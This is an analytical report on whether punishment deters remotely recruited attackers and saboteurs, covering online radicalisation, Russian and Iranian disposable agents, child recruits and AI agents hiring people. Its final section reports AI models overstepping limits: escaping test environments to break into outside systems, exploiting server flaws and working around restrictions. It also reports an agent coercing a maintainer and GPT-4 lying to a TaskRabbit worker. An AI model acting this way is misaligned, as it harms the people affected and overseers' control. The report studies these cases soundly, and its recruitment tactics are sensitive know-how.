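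A government can also reward people for staying out of terrorism. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, compared punishment with rewards in Israel's treatment of Palestinians. Terrorism generally fell after conciliatory acts, but rose or showed no clear change after repressive ones. Conciliation may have worked by making the surrounding population less willing to shelter or admire attackers, so the finding does not show that each would-be attacker weighed the rewards.

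Backlash may not be common everywhere. Wolfowicz and Salama (2025), in *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?*, compared Canada and Sweden and found that arrests affected the risk of later extremist violence differently in the two countries. They concluded that findings from one country may not apply to another, which is a good reason not to use Northern Ireland or Israel to predict what would happen in, say, Germany.

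### People who radicalise online

The studies so far mostly concern conflicts involving organised groups with many supporters nearby. People who radicalise online are a closer comparison for recruits who never meet their recruiter, because they too are persuaded from a distance.

Fewer extremists are radicalised online than news coverage suggests. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, in *Lone Actor Terrorism*, summarise their study of 235 convicted extremists in England and Wales, which used confidential risk assessments written by psychologists and probation officers. Only 29 of the 235 met a strict definition of online radicalisation. Almost 80 per cent of the online cases involved non-violent offences, and 41 per cent involved offences committed entirely on the internet, such as possessing or sharing terrorist material. The assessors judged this group to have the least intent and ability to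 commit violence.

The study leaves out attackers who died and anyone the police never identified, some of whom may have been the most dangerous. Roshonara Choudhry, who apparently radicalised alone online, was convicted after stabbing the British MP Stephen Timms over his vote for the Iraq war.

Hamid and Ariza, in *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation*, studied only jihadists involved in completed or thwarted attacks, 439 people across 245 attacks in eight Western countries from 2014 to 2021. They classed 18 per cent as mostly radicalised online and 54 per cent as mostly radicalised offline, by friends, relatives or other people they met in person. For most of the rest, either both settings had mattered or the evidence was too thin to tell.

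Nine of the 77 people in the online group (12 per cent) completed an attack, compared with 68 of the 238 in the offline group (29 per cent). The offline group's success rate was therefore about two and a half times as high. Hamid and Ariza describe the offline group as three times as successful because they compare the number who succeeded with the number who failed in each group. In total, 370 people died in the offline group's attacks and seven in the online group's.

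Both completion rates are probably too high, because the database includes every publicly known completed attack but misses the many thwarted attacks that never become public.

At these rates, an online recruiter would need eight or nine people willing to attack for each one who went through with it. That is wasteful, but deterrence doesn't explain the failures, because everyone in the database had ignored the threat of punishment. The 68 online plotters who failed did so mostly because somebody stopped them.

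Many of these recruits are very young. Fortune reports that about a third of the terrorism suspects arrested in the EU in 2025 were under 18. In Hamid and Ariza's database, 38 per cent of minors had radicalised online, compared with 15 per cent of adults. Trying more teenagers as adults may not deter them. In a Florida study that Nagin cites, offending barely changed when young people reached the age at which they faced harsher courts. That study concerned ordinary crime, and nobody has done a similar one for terrorism.

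### How lone actors give themselves away

Lone actors' reputation for being almost impossible to detect is partly deserved, because they have no accomplices who might talk, make a mistake or turn out to be informers. In Hamid and Ariza's database, 60 per cent of people who had radicalised offline and acted alone completed their attacks, compared with 19 per cent of those who acted in groups. Among people who had radicalised online, the figures were 18 per cent for those who acted alone and 5 per cent for those in groups.

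But many lone actors tell others their plans anyway. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 lone actors in the United States and Europe. In about 64 per cent of cases, the offender had told family or friends that he intended to do something connected with terrorism. The sample included only people who had been convicted or had died in the act, so the figure doesn't measure how often such talk leads to violence. Many people make threats they never carry out, and family and friends can't easily tell which threats are serious.

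Hamid and Ariza found that at least 35 per cent of the social media users in their database posted about their extreme ideas before completing an attack. Posting an extreme idea is much less informative than revealing a plan, because a great many people post such ideas. Plotters' requests for help were more useful to police. Several plotters who had radicalised online were caught after they unknowingly approached an informant or an undercover officer on social media.

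Hamid and Ariza classed eight people as having no social contact with other extremists, online or offline. All eight completed their attacks, though they killed nobody. This fits the idea that plotters are detected through their contact with others. However, the researchers counted people in this group only if the authorities had publicly described them that way, and officials may be more likely to do so after an attack than after quietly preventing one. Eight people are also too few to support a general rule.

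Police may fail to stop someone they know about. Forty-seven per cent of those who completed attacks were already known to counterterrorism police or had been under surveillance at some point. No country has nearly enough officers to watch everyone with such a record. Kenyon and colleagues report that lone actors usually take longer than members of groups between their first preparations and their arrest, which leaves more time for somebody to notice.

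### Why nobody has isolated the threat of punishment

None of this research measures how many people considered an attack but decided against it for fear of prison. Such people rarely tell anyone, and they don't appear in databases of attackers or convicts. Punishment will always look useless in a study that includes only people who went ahead, as it does in interviews with imprisoned drug couriers.

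Attacks are also too rare for most statistical methods. The EU had 45 in 2025, in ten of its 27 countries. If a new law reduced attacks by a tenth, the whole EU would have four or five fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers studying only people who had radicalised online would have even fewer cases.

An arrest removes someone who might have attacked, warns his friends, angers some of them, and may lead the police to others. Governments tend to lengthen sentences after a serious attack, when they are also hiring more investigators and closing extremist websites. If attacks then decline, any of these measures could be responsible, or the movement behind the attacks may have lost support.

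A better test would measure offending just after a government lengthens a sentence. Suppose the sentence for an offence rises from five years to ten. For the first five years, the new law keeps nobody in prison who would have been free under the old one, so an immediate fall in offending can't come from extra incapacitation and is more likely to be deterrence. The test would work only if the government changed nothing else at the same time, people at risk of offending heard about the new law, and there were enough offences to measure a change. Propaganda offences might be common enough, but studying them would reveal little about people willing to kill.

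Researchers could also ask people with extreme views how they would respond to hypothetical penalties, as Pogarsky did with students who imagined driving home drunk. The answers would at least show whether any of them would hesitate more at twenty years in prison than at five. But the most committed people would probably refuse to take part or use their answers to show how brave they were.

### Attackers who expect to die

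An attacker who sees dying in the attack as martyrdom counts being killed as part of the gain, so the usual weighing of punishment against gain does not apply to him. A death penalty might even appeal to him as a second chance at martyrdom. Prison may still be unwelcome because it means he failed and survived. If so, he will try harder to avoid capture beforehand, but he has no reason to give up the attack.

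Unlike martyrs, suicidal people may not care much about the cause. The threat of a thirty-year sentence means little to them because they don't expect to live through those years. It could matter again if the wish to die passes, as it does for some people. Recruiters therefore have a reason to hurry them, and delaying them by a few weeks may do more to prevent an attack than a longer sentence would.

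Mental illness is harder to generalise about. A delusion may prevent someone from recognising that an act is a crime, or convince him that the police can't arrest him. Depression may make prison seem no worse than his present life. But many people with a diagnosis weigh ordinary risks about as well as anyone else, so a history of mental illness doesn't by itself show that an attacker was beyond deterrence. It also doesn't show that he would have been harmless without a recruiter.

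Even attackers who expect to die often depend on helpers who expect to live. In Hamid and Ariza's database, 63 per cent acted in groups, and someone may have to rent the car, lend the money or find the weapon. A cousin who sympathises with the cause but has a job and two children is much easier to frighten than the bomber. Long sentences for knowingly helping might therefore prevent some attacks even if they don't deter the attacker. They would have little effect where the attacker needs only a kitchen knife, or where his helpers don't know what they are helping with.

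## Whether arrests constrain a foreign state that hires strangers online

Russian and Iranian intelligence services often recruit strangers on the messaging app Telegram by offering them money, whereas a terrorist organisation usually has to convince people of a cause before they will take risks for it. Researchers call these recruits disposable agents, meaning civilians who spy or commit sabotage for a foreign state that abandons them if police catch them.

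Foreign intelligence services that hire strangers online are the closest human parallel to an AI that recruits people from a distance. Their handlers are beyond the reach of local police, have a state's money to spend, and usually know their recruits only through messages. They also lose little when a recruit goes to prison. If arrests restrain even these handlers, they might also restrain an AI recruiter.

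### Russia's recruits in Europe

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, keep a dataset of sabotage and similar attacks in Europe that they attribute to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including 31 in Poland and 20 in France, and 172 people who took part.

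About 95 per cent of these people had no formal ties to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive, and with one exception even those who sympathised with the Kremlin also wanted to be paid. Handlers often started people on simple jobs for very small sums, then raised both the pay and the seriousness of the task. ICCT divides the perpetrators into five types, which overlap:

| Type | Who they are | Why the threat of prison is weak |
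|---|---|---|
| Youngsters | 11 people under 18 and 14 aged 18 to 21, many without a stable income | Ignorance and desperation: recruiters lie about the job, and many recruits don't know who the client is |
| Settled diaspora | The largest group, most often Ukrainians, and mostly in their thirties to fifties | Desperation: many are unemployed or in debt |
| Criminals, hooligans and subversives | 44 people with criminal records, 12 from hooligan circles and 10 with far-right links | Experience of crime; sometimes a false story about the target |
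| Believers | 26 people with a clear pro-Kremlin stance | Conviction, though most also accepted money |
| Travellers | About half of all perpetrators, who came from abroad for the job and left at once | A lower chance of arrest |

Ignorance, desperation and conviction explain three of these types fairly well, but not the criminals or the travellers. The 44 people with criminal records, 26 per cent of the total, already knew something about police and courts. Russian handlers have recruited in prisons and organised operations from inside them. A state can also cancel a punishment. ICCT describes people convicted or wanted in Russia who suddenly disappeared from wanted lists and later appeared in Europe as saboteurs.

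Most travellers earned only a few hundred euros, which is surprisingly little if they feared a long sentence. They may have expected to be home before anyone looked for them, and someone from Moldova or Serbia has little reason to know what sentence a French court would impose. Believers, who were committed to Russia, often earned several thousand euros. ICCT suggests they earned more because they were willing to attempt more sophisticated attacks.

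Recruiters can also exploit beliefs they do not share, which lets them recruit people who don't support their aims but are angry enough about something else. After an agent once failed to burn down a house, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. Other Russian-backed channels posed as British far-right groups and encouraged attacks on mosques.

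Not all of these recruits were strangers, however. Many Ukrainian refugees from occupied territory heard from someone they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence. Friends played a large part in recruiting the youngest group, and about 90 per cent of all perpetrators worked with at least one other person. In September 2025, Serbian police arrested 11 people linked to attacks on Jewish and Muslim sites in and around Paris. A twelfth man, who had reportedly trained them in Serbia, remained at large. An AI would not have old acquaintances or a trainer in Serbia at the start, but it could ask its first recruits to bring in friends.

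### Dylan Earl and the warehouse fire

One of these chains of friends burned a warehouse in Leyton, east London, on 20 March 2024. The businesses there sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. Nobody was hurt, but the fire caused about £1.3 million in damage and related losses. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicester, had arranged the fire for the Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation that the Russian state had taken over the year before.

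Earl had joined a Wagner chat channel on Telegram in June 2023 and knew his handlers as "Privet Bot" and "Lucky Strike". He offered the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves. Reeves recruited a friend, Nii Mensah, who brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. According to the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), only Earl knew at the time that the fire was for Russia.

The judge sentenced Earl to 23 years, with 17 in custody and six on licence, which means supervision after release. Nine of the custodial years were for the fire, six were for planning attacks on a Russian dissident's restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair, and two were for dealing cocaine. Reeves received 13 years in total, and the three men who went to the warehouse received between eight and ten.

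ICCT lists Earl's group among the believers, but the judge found that Earl's main motive was "simple and ugly greed" and that his pro-Russian messages may have been role play. The others in the group can hardly have set the fire out of loyalty to Russia, since they didn't know it was involved. So ICCT's estimate that 15 per cent of perpetrators were believers may be too high.

The arsonists knew they were committing arson, so the ordinary penalty could have deterred them. But the judge also increased their sentences because the fire had a terrorist connection they had not known about. She compared them to a burglar who steals a locked case without knowing that it holds medicine for a gravely ill person. This may be a fair way to assess harm, but a penalty that depends on something the recruiter hides can deter only people who suspect it. She wanted the sentences to send a signal to "all other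 potential candidates", who might at least learn to distrust anonymous offers.

Some of the people around Earl considered the legal risk. He tried to hire Ashton Evans, a drug customer in Wales, for the Mayfair attack. Evans offered to arrange it for £25,000 but wanted a way to do it without hurting anyone, because otherwise it would be "terror" level serious. Reeves told a friend that his new jobs could lead to a terrorism prosecution. Both men kept negotiating, but they may not have been sincere. Evans told police that he had been stringing Earl along over a drug refund, and the judge accepted that Reeves may have hoped to trick Earl into paying him for the fire.

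Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, and the judge concluded that the Mayfair plan would very likely have gone ahead without the arrest. The arrest therefore prevented a serious crime through incapacitation, even though the threat of arrest had not deterred Earl or Reeves.

### What a recruiter loses by using amateurs

Earl's handlers thought the men had set the fire clumsily and apparently refused to pay the full fee. LBC reports that the court heard the arsonists described as "amateurs" who never received the money they were promised. Earl told a psychiatrist that he received 5,000 euros in cryptocurrency. If so, Wagner paid less than 0.5 per cent of the cost of the damage it caused. Like drug traffickers and scammers, a state could easily afford to pay more if harsher sentences made recruits ask for it.

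The prices offered are weak evidence of how much recruits fear prison. The channels posing as far-right groups offered £100 for videos of vandalism at mosques and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. The second job carries a longer sentence, but it is also harder and more valuable to the recruiter, so nobody can tell how much of the extra pay is for the risk. Car drivers on the Californian border were a better test because their work was much the same whatever they carried.

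Amateurs also fail. In September 2024 a network run by Russian military intelligence tried twice to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplied Ukraine. It sent a different pair of men each time, and the second pair couldn't get the equipment to catch fire. The network also sent a Cuban to assess the damage and used a Colombian intermediary in Spain. Several foreigners risked arrest for a small result. But the network found a second pair within the month, so it could evidently replace people for this kind of work quickly.

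Russia seems to choose recruits more carefully for more demanding attacks. In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up railway tracks in eastern Poland, and one train narrowly missed the gap. They had entered Poland for the attack and left for Belarus immediately afterwards. One of them reportedly had a long relationship with Russian intelligence and had taken part in an earlier bombing attempt in Ukraine. He would presumably be harder to replace than a teenager hired to spray graffiti, but he was also harder to arrest.

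A recruiter who uses amateurs also loses some secrecy. Earl gave Evans part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire, and Reeves boasted to a friend about working for Wagner. Evans or the friend could have called the police. But, as the judge pointed out, "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture". The amateurs' carelessness put the operation and themselves at risk, but it did little to identify the people giving the orders.

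The recruiter may not be a Russian officer either. UNITED24 Media identifies the man who hired at least a dozen saboteurs in 2024 as a Cuban-born dance instructor living in Russia. An intelligence service that uses such a recruiter can sacrifice him too if investigators get past the saboteurs he hired.

Russia relies on amateurs partly because of an earlier constraint. Sahuquillo (2026), in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*, writes that Russia lost many of its agents in Europe when governments expelled them after the invasion of Ukraine, and has since been trying to rebuild its capacity there. This is roughly what the constraint view predicts, since Russia had to accept less capable help. But European governments imposed this constraint by removing trained officers, whom Russia could not quickly replace, not by giving longer sentences to the people it hired instead.

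### Whether the Russian campaign has slowed

ICCT's dataset includes 12 incidents from the second half of 2025 and early 2026, or about one and a half a month, down from an average of about three and a half a month over the preceding three years or so. ICCT is confident that Russia's campaign "has not abated", but these figures are less clear.

The recent fall in incidents may not be real, because ICCT often learns of them late. Of the 41 it added in its latest update, 29 had happened before the summer of 2025, including 20 in 2024. Finding about 15 more from the most recent months would bring those months up to the earlier average. Russia was still carrying out attacks after four years of arrests, but the dataset can't yet show whether arrests have made them less frequent.

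The dataset also can't show how likely a recruit is to be caught. Investigators find it much easier to attribute an attack to Russia when they have a suspect and his phone, so unsolved attacks are probably missing. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, whereas the dataset has only 15 German incidents over four years. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but German authorities rarely identify the perpetrators, so a recruit there who expects to get away with it may well be right.

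The dataset probably makes disposable agents look clumsier than they are, because careful ones are less likely to appear in it.

Arrests, when they happen, may take a long time. In Latvia, a group working for Russian intelligence burned a company's property in autumn 2023 and prepared another attack early the next year. Police detained three of the suspects in spring 2025, about 18 months after the fire. An arrest that late may still deter others, but the group can keep working until then.

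### Israelis who work for Iran

Israel seems to catch recruits more quickly. Police arrested Alexander Granovsky of Petah Tikva in December 2024, after he had been in contact with an Iranian handler for about three weeks. By then he had set fire to nine vehicles. A much higher chance of arrest should make any deterrent effect on recruits easier to detect.

Counts of the Israeli cases differ because sources count different things. In July 2025, JNS's *Israel launches campaign against Iranian recruitment attempts* reported more than 35 indictments over the previous year. By February 2026, police had counted about 40 indictments involving some 70 people since October 2023, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Israeli journalist Lior Shalev (2026), in the Hebrew article *You Heard About Them When They Were Arrested on Suspicion of Spying for Iran*, says police had arrested nearly 100 people in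 two years. Shalev also reports 197 indictments since October 2023, but these cover service to any enemy, not only Iran.

Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, publishes annual figures. Iran International reports that in 2024 prosecutors indicted 27 Israelis in 13 serious cases, and the number of people detained rose by about 400 per cent from 2023. In 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post, prosecutors indicted 25 people, the authorities thwarted 120 incidents, and Iranian attempts to recruit Israelis rose by 400 per cent.

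Officials and journalists often cite rising arrests as proof that deterrence has failed, but arrests depend on three things:

arrests = people approached × share who agree × share of those whom police catch

Arrests can rise even when the threat of prison deters people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran approaches 10,000 people, one per cent agree, and police arrest half of those, or 50 people. The next year, fear of prison halves the share who agree, but Iran approaches 50,000 people. Police again catch half of those who agree, which makes 125 arrests. Better policing can also raise arrests, as it probably did with Singapore's money mules.

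Taken literally, the Shin Bet's figures are evidence of surprisingly strong deterrence. Attempts grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025 while the number of people indicted fell slightly, so people indicted per attempt fell by about four fifths. Long sentences can hardly explain this drop, because Ynet reported that only one defendant in this wave of cases had been sentenced, and the next sentence came in February 2026. Publicity about arrests might explain some of the drop.

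However, the comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Iran may have sent many more messages to people who were never likely to answer. Prosecutors may not have indicted everyone police caught late in the year. The two years' counts may not measure the same thing, since the 13 "serious affairs" of 2024 and the 120 "incidents" of 2025 differ by a factor of nine, not five. The Shin Bet also cannot know about every message people ignored.

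### Slow sentences and quick arrests

Israeli courts had sentenced only eight of these defendants by October 2026, according to Shalev. The first was Moti Maman, a man in his seventies who had entered Iran twice and discussed killing Israeli leaders. He received ten years in April 2025. The Yeshiva World's *Israeli Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting With Iranian Agents* quotes the judge as wanting the punishment to send a clear message about the consequences of such contacts. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) quotes Maman telling interrogators that, because "we are only human", he didn't know how he would have reacted to a million dollars.

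Later sentences varied widely. Elimelech Stern, a religious student who passed on jobs to two other people, received three years in February 2026. Dmitry Cohen received eight and a half years in June for photographing infrastructure and other sites. Tahrir Safadi, a student from the Golan Heights who passed on information about tank movements and missile strikes, received 11 years. Granovsky received the longest sentence, 13 and a half years, in September. The offences differed, but a recruit could learn little from these cases about his own likely sentence.

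Despite the policy of refusing plea deals in Iranian cases, Granovsky pleaded guilty and received a sentence both sides had agreed on, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Petah Tikva man sentenced to 13.5 years for aiding Iranian agent*. A plea deal can evidently produce a long sentence too, though this one came 21 months after his arrest.

The arrest itself can be severe, which officials overlook when they complain that these delays weaken deterrence. Shalev describes a special wing at Damon Prison, now closed, where dozens of detainees slept crowded together on the floor. Guards took them out of their cells only blindfolded and with their hands cuffed behind their backs. Israeli media covered the wing's opening, so anyone who followed the news knew that punishment could begin on the day of arrest, long before a trial.

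In December 2026, prosecutors indicted five Israelis aged 19 to 22, one of them a serving soldier, over contact with an Iranian operative that October and November. The five allegedly began working for the operative within weeks of Granovsky's record sentence. If the allegations are true, neither that sentence nor two years of arrests deterred them, though nobody knows how many others refused such work.

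### How the Israeli recruits weighed the danger

At least one of the five accused was allegedly aware of the risk. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran*, an acquaintance in Ukraine first offered one of them work following people suspected of theft or infidelity. Later, when the operative asked for photographs of an airport, another defendant allegedly told his friends that this was obviously Iranian espionage, and one friend replied that they should demand more money.

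Like the drug couriers in California, this man apparently wanted more money for more risk. Granovsky did much the same when his handler sent him to photograph a power station in Hadera. He saw guards, left without taking the photographs and asked for more money. The guards deterred him from that job, but he continued to accept others. He also told his handler that he wouldn't kill or wound anyone, so an offer that might have persuaded him to start another fire might not have persuaded him to commit murder.

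One of the defendants asked a woman in Eilat to film the coast again because the operative had disliked the first attempt. She recognised the place as a military base and refused. She may have feared prison, or she may not have wanted to help an enemy.

Other recruits knew less about who they were working for, or chose not to find out. New Lines Magazine describes jobs as trivial as buying a packet of cigarettes and photographing it. Cohen's handler called himself David and claimed to run a private investigation firm, according to The Yeshiva World's *NATIONAL SECURITY BREACH*. Stern said he didn't know for certain that his handler worked for a hostile state, but the court decided that he had suspected it and preferred "to turn a blind eye".

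Small first jobs make it easier for recruits to stay unaware of the risk. Someone paid to photograph cigarettes has no reason to think about prison, and each later request is only a little stranger than the last. By the time he recognises the danger, he may be afraid to go to the police. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Jails Soldier for Sending Missile Intercept Videos to Iran Agent* describes a soldier who told someone in his unit about his contact with a foreign agent. A military court sentenced him to five years in prison, which might make other soldiers less willing to tell anyone about similar contact.

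Iran also has trouble trusting the strangers it recruits. In spring 2026, prosecutors accused a man of taking more than 75,000 shekels from an Iranian agent, and accused his friend of using AI to forge two documents about secret Israeli and American plans to attack Iran. The first man admitted that he had known he was dealing with an Iranian but said he was only trying to "scam" him, according to The Jerusalem Post. Recruiters who hire strangers for money will get some who cheat, and a secret document is harder to verify than an arson job, for which they can demand a video of the burning car. This limits what a remote recruiter can do, but the limit doesn't come from punishment.

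### Children whom the law reaches less

If recruiters look for people whom threats barely deter, children are an obvious choice. Courts usually punish children less and cannot convict those below a certain age. By mid-2025, Ukraine's security service had detained more than 700 people on suspicion of sabotage, arson or bombings for Russia, and about a quarter were minors. Shalev mentions a 13-year-old in Israel whom a handler asked to photograph an air-defence battery. Israeli prosecutors indicted a 14-year-old in March 2026 for paid graffiti and filming.

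Leniency may not be the main reason recruiters use children, though. Children are also easy to reach online, willing to work for small sums and likely to believe what they are told. ICCT reports that Russian recruiters have used TikTok and presented tasks as challenges in a game. The youngest person in its European dataset was 16, which is old enough to face prosecution in most European countries. If handlers had been seeking children too young to be convicted, the dataset should include some younger recruits, unless the authorities kept those cases out of public view.

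Prison may not be the greatest danger recruits face. In Ukraine, some died when handlers remotely set off the bombs they were carrying. A teenager who understood that this might happen would probably refuse almost any payment, whatever the prison sentence, but one who believes he is delivering a parcel won't be deterred by either danger. Killing the recruit also removes a witness to what the handler did. This is the clearest case of treating a proxy as expendable, and it would make little sense unless the handler expected to find a replacement.

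Swedish gangs are a better example of recruiters exploiting the law. They have hired children under 15, long the age of criminal responsibility in Sweden, to carry out shootings and bombings. In 2025 the government proposed lowering that age to 13 for the most serious crimes. Supporters of such a change argue that gangs choose these children because courts can't sentence them. Opponents expect gangs to hire even younger children, and doubt that a 13-year-old who agrees to shoot a stranger has thought about prison.

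The dispute extends beyond organised crime. ICCT has suggested that Russia may have subcontracted some of its Scandinavian operations to Iran, which has worked with the Swedish criminal network Foxtrot. This is only a hypothesis to explain why the dataset contains so few Scandinavian incidents. But if a state can hire a gang that hires a child, the person facing punishment is even further removed from the state that wanted the crime.

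### Denmark lowers the age to 14

In 2010 Denmark's parliament voted to lower the age of criminal responsibility from 15 to 14, partly to deter young people from crime. The lower limit lasted 20 months, so researchers could compare 14-year-olds before, during and after the change.

Damm, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Lowering the Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*, used official records on 162,959 young people to measure how likely each person was to commit a crime in each month, allowing for a decline in youth crime that had already begun. The team's 2017 working paper drew on police records that include children too young to prosecute. Without such records, 14-year-olds would have appeared to start offending on the day the law changed.

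Damm and colleagues found no sign that the threat of prosecution reduced any type of crime among 14-year-olds. Reported crimes by this group increased while the lower age limit was in force, mainly among those who had offended before. Schrøder (2017), summarising the 2017 results, adds that reoffending within 18 months rose by 10 per cent among 14-year-old offenders whose cases went through the legal system.

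This is some of the best evidence on whether criminal liability deters children, because the law changed for one age group and then changed back. However, police may have recorded more offences by 14-year-olds once prosecutors could use the records. That could explain some of the reported increase and might also hide a small deterrent effect, but better recording is unlikely to have hidden a large one across every type of crime.

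The result probably applies to many children who accept jobs online, since they are unlikely to know more about the law than other 14-year-olds. It is less informative about gangs, because the study measured how children behaved, not how recruiters chose them. A gang that can no longer promise 14-year-olds that nothing will happen to them may stop hiring them, even if the children never think about the law.

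It could then turn to younger children. Damm and colleagues found no change in crime among Danish 13-year-olds, but most of the crimes in their data were presumably ordinary youth offences, with no recruiter looking for someone below the new age limit. A Swedish gang that wanted someone the courts couldn't sentence would have a reason to look for a younger child.

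## What is known about AI systems hiring or persuading people

Nobody has publicly documented a case of an AI system choosing human offenders and directing them for its own purposes. AI systems have broken into computers without being told to, clients have used software to hire strangers for dubious work, and a chatbot encouraged a man who was planning to kill the Queen. An AI recruiter would combine these abilities, but so far that has happened only in scenarios and tests.

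A convincing case would need evidence that the AI chose the crime, that it found or instructed the person who carried it out, and that no human had asked for the crime. The last point would be the hardest to prove, because a person who wants a crime done can use software to hide their involvement.

### What AI systems have done without instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note that the models did this "with no direct human instruction". Anthropic soon afterwards disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

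Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents. Its model Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around limits on what it could read online. It recruited no one in these incidents. The targets were computers, which an AI can reach by itself, but it would need a person for a physical act such as setting fire to a warehouse.

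An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) published a personal attack on a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library, after he rejected its code. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. Accepting the code would not have been a crime, though. In the same researchers' simulations, some models coached people to disclose confidential information.

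An older test came closer to hiring. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside evaluators tested whether the model could get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether the client was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have a vision impairment to get the help. However, the evaluators had set up the task and carried out some of the steps themselves.

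### A marketplace where software hires people

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, and within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February.

According to the site's records, clients posted 204 tasks through the ordinary website and 99 through software channels. Of the tasks posted through software, 52 came through an interface that any program can use and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software.

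An AI did not necessarily decide to post these 99 tasks, since a person can write a short program that posts them or tell an AI model exactly what to ask for. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this, and describe agents that go beyond their users' wishes as only "partially observed" in their data.

Some of the postings showed signs of automation. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Another client told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the client's own computer, which suggests that a program wrote the instructions. These signs make it likely that software did much of the posting, but they don't show who chose the tasks. Spammers, for example, have used software to send their messages for decades. The figure of 99 could be too low, because a program can operate a web browser and look like an ordinary visitor.

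One of the better-known tasks shows how hard it is to tell whether a person was involved in an agent's request. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes an agent asking for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that a person had reviewed the request, but David presumably knew about it, since he had to be there.

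### What the tasks asked for

Two coders independently looked for tasks that raised security concerns and sorted them into six kinds of abuse:

| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median offer per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as someone else in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
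| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting round login security | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

Some of these are obviously dishonest. Phoning a library is not, but the coders included such calls because a client could use the same method to gather information for a crime. The library calls are also some of the study's best evidence of automation. The account-creation and impersonation requests that Mehta and Deshkumar reproduce are weaker evidence because they came through the ordinary website, where a person could have typed them in.

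The table adds up to 35 tasks, but Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51 abusive tasks when they later tested ways to screen out abuse. They don't explain the difference. Abusive tasks therefore made up between about a tenth and a sixth of the market.

The study's often-quoted median price of $25 per worker covers the whole market, and clients offered less than that for most kinds of abusive task. These low prices are weak evidence that RentAHuman workers saw little legal risk. Drug couriers in California earned more for loads that carried longer sentences, but a task like following an account takes a few seconds, which could itself explain a low price. The prices are also only offers, and nobody knows how many clients paid.

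Mehta and Deshkumar report a total of 50,953 applications, but their breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953, which fits their other figures better. The median task attracted 29 applications. An offer of $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, which they call textbook money-mule recruitment, attracted 35, and the request for help with one-time passcodes attracted 79. A recruiter with that many applicants could lose several to arrest and still have someone to hire.

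The number of applications doesn't show how many people did the work. The 303 tasks had room for 12,049 workers, and clients had filled at most two or three per cent of those places. Some workers may have done the job without being hired. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a task required and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Lavrynovych, the London arsonist, also did what his handler asked and was never paid.

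Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules to detect signs of abuse, such as requests to create accounts or to continue the conversation on another app. The rules flagged 52 tasks, of which the coders had judged 51 abusive and one harmless. This result may overstate how well the rules would work on new tasks, because the researchers wrote them after studying the same 303 tasks. Clients could also reword their requests to avoid being flagged, and rules like these can't catch a harmless-looking errand that forms part of a crime.

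### Whether workers know who is hiring them

Workers on RentAHuman could not tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them. The site labelled the client "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through software. Workers also saw only their own task, not its purpose.

People can recognise a crime without knowing that the client is an AI. A request for a hundred email accounts looks suspicious whoever sends it, so the threat of punishment could deter people from accepting. But a worker asked to phone a library sees nothing illegal, so the threat gives them no reason to refuse. Some drug couriers and disposable agents are hard to deter because they are similarly unaware of the crime, and an AI client would not need a new method to keep workers unaware.

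The labels had changed by 31 May 2026, the date of the 779 tasks examined in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026). All but one of the tasks came from RentAHuman, and 72 were labelled as having an agent or bot as the client. Those 72 were posted under only 20 display names. Users or the platforms supply these labels, so they don't prove that an AI acted independently either. Three quarters of the 72 tasks required physical-world work, compared with 45 per cent of tasks labelled as coming from humans. But 30 of the 72 were for research fieldwork, so a few clients with similar needs could account for much of the difference.

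Clients who never meet their workers need proof that the work was done. Clients asked for a photograph in 37 per cent of all the tasks, and for something that identified the worker in 31 per cent. Such proof may help investigators later, but they will learn much more from it about the worker than about the client.

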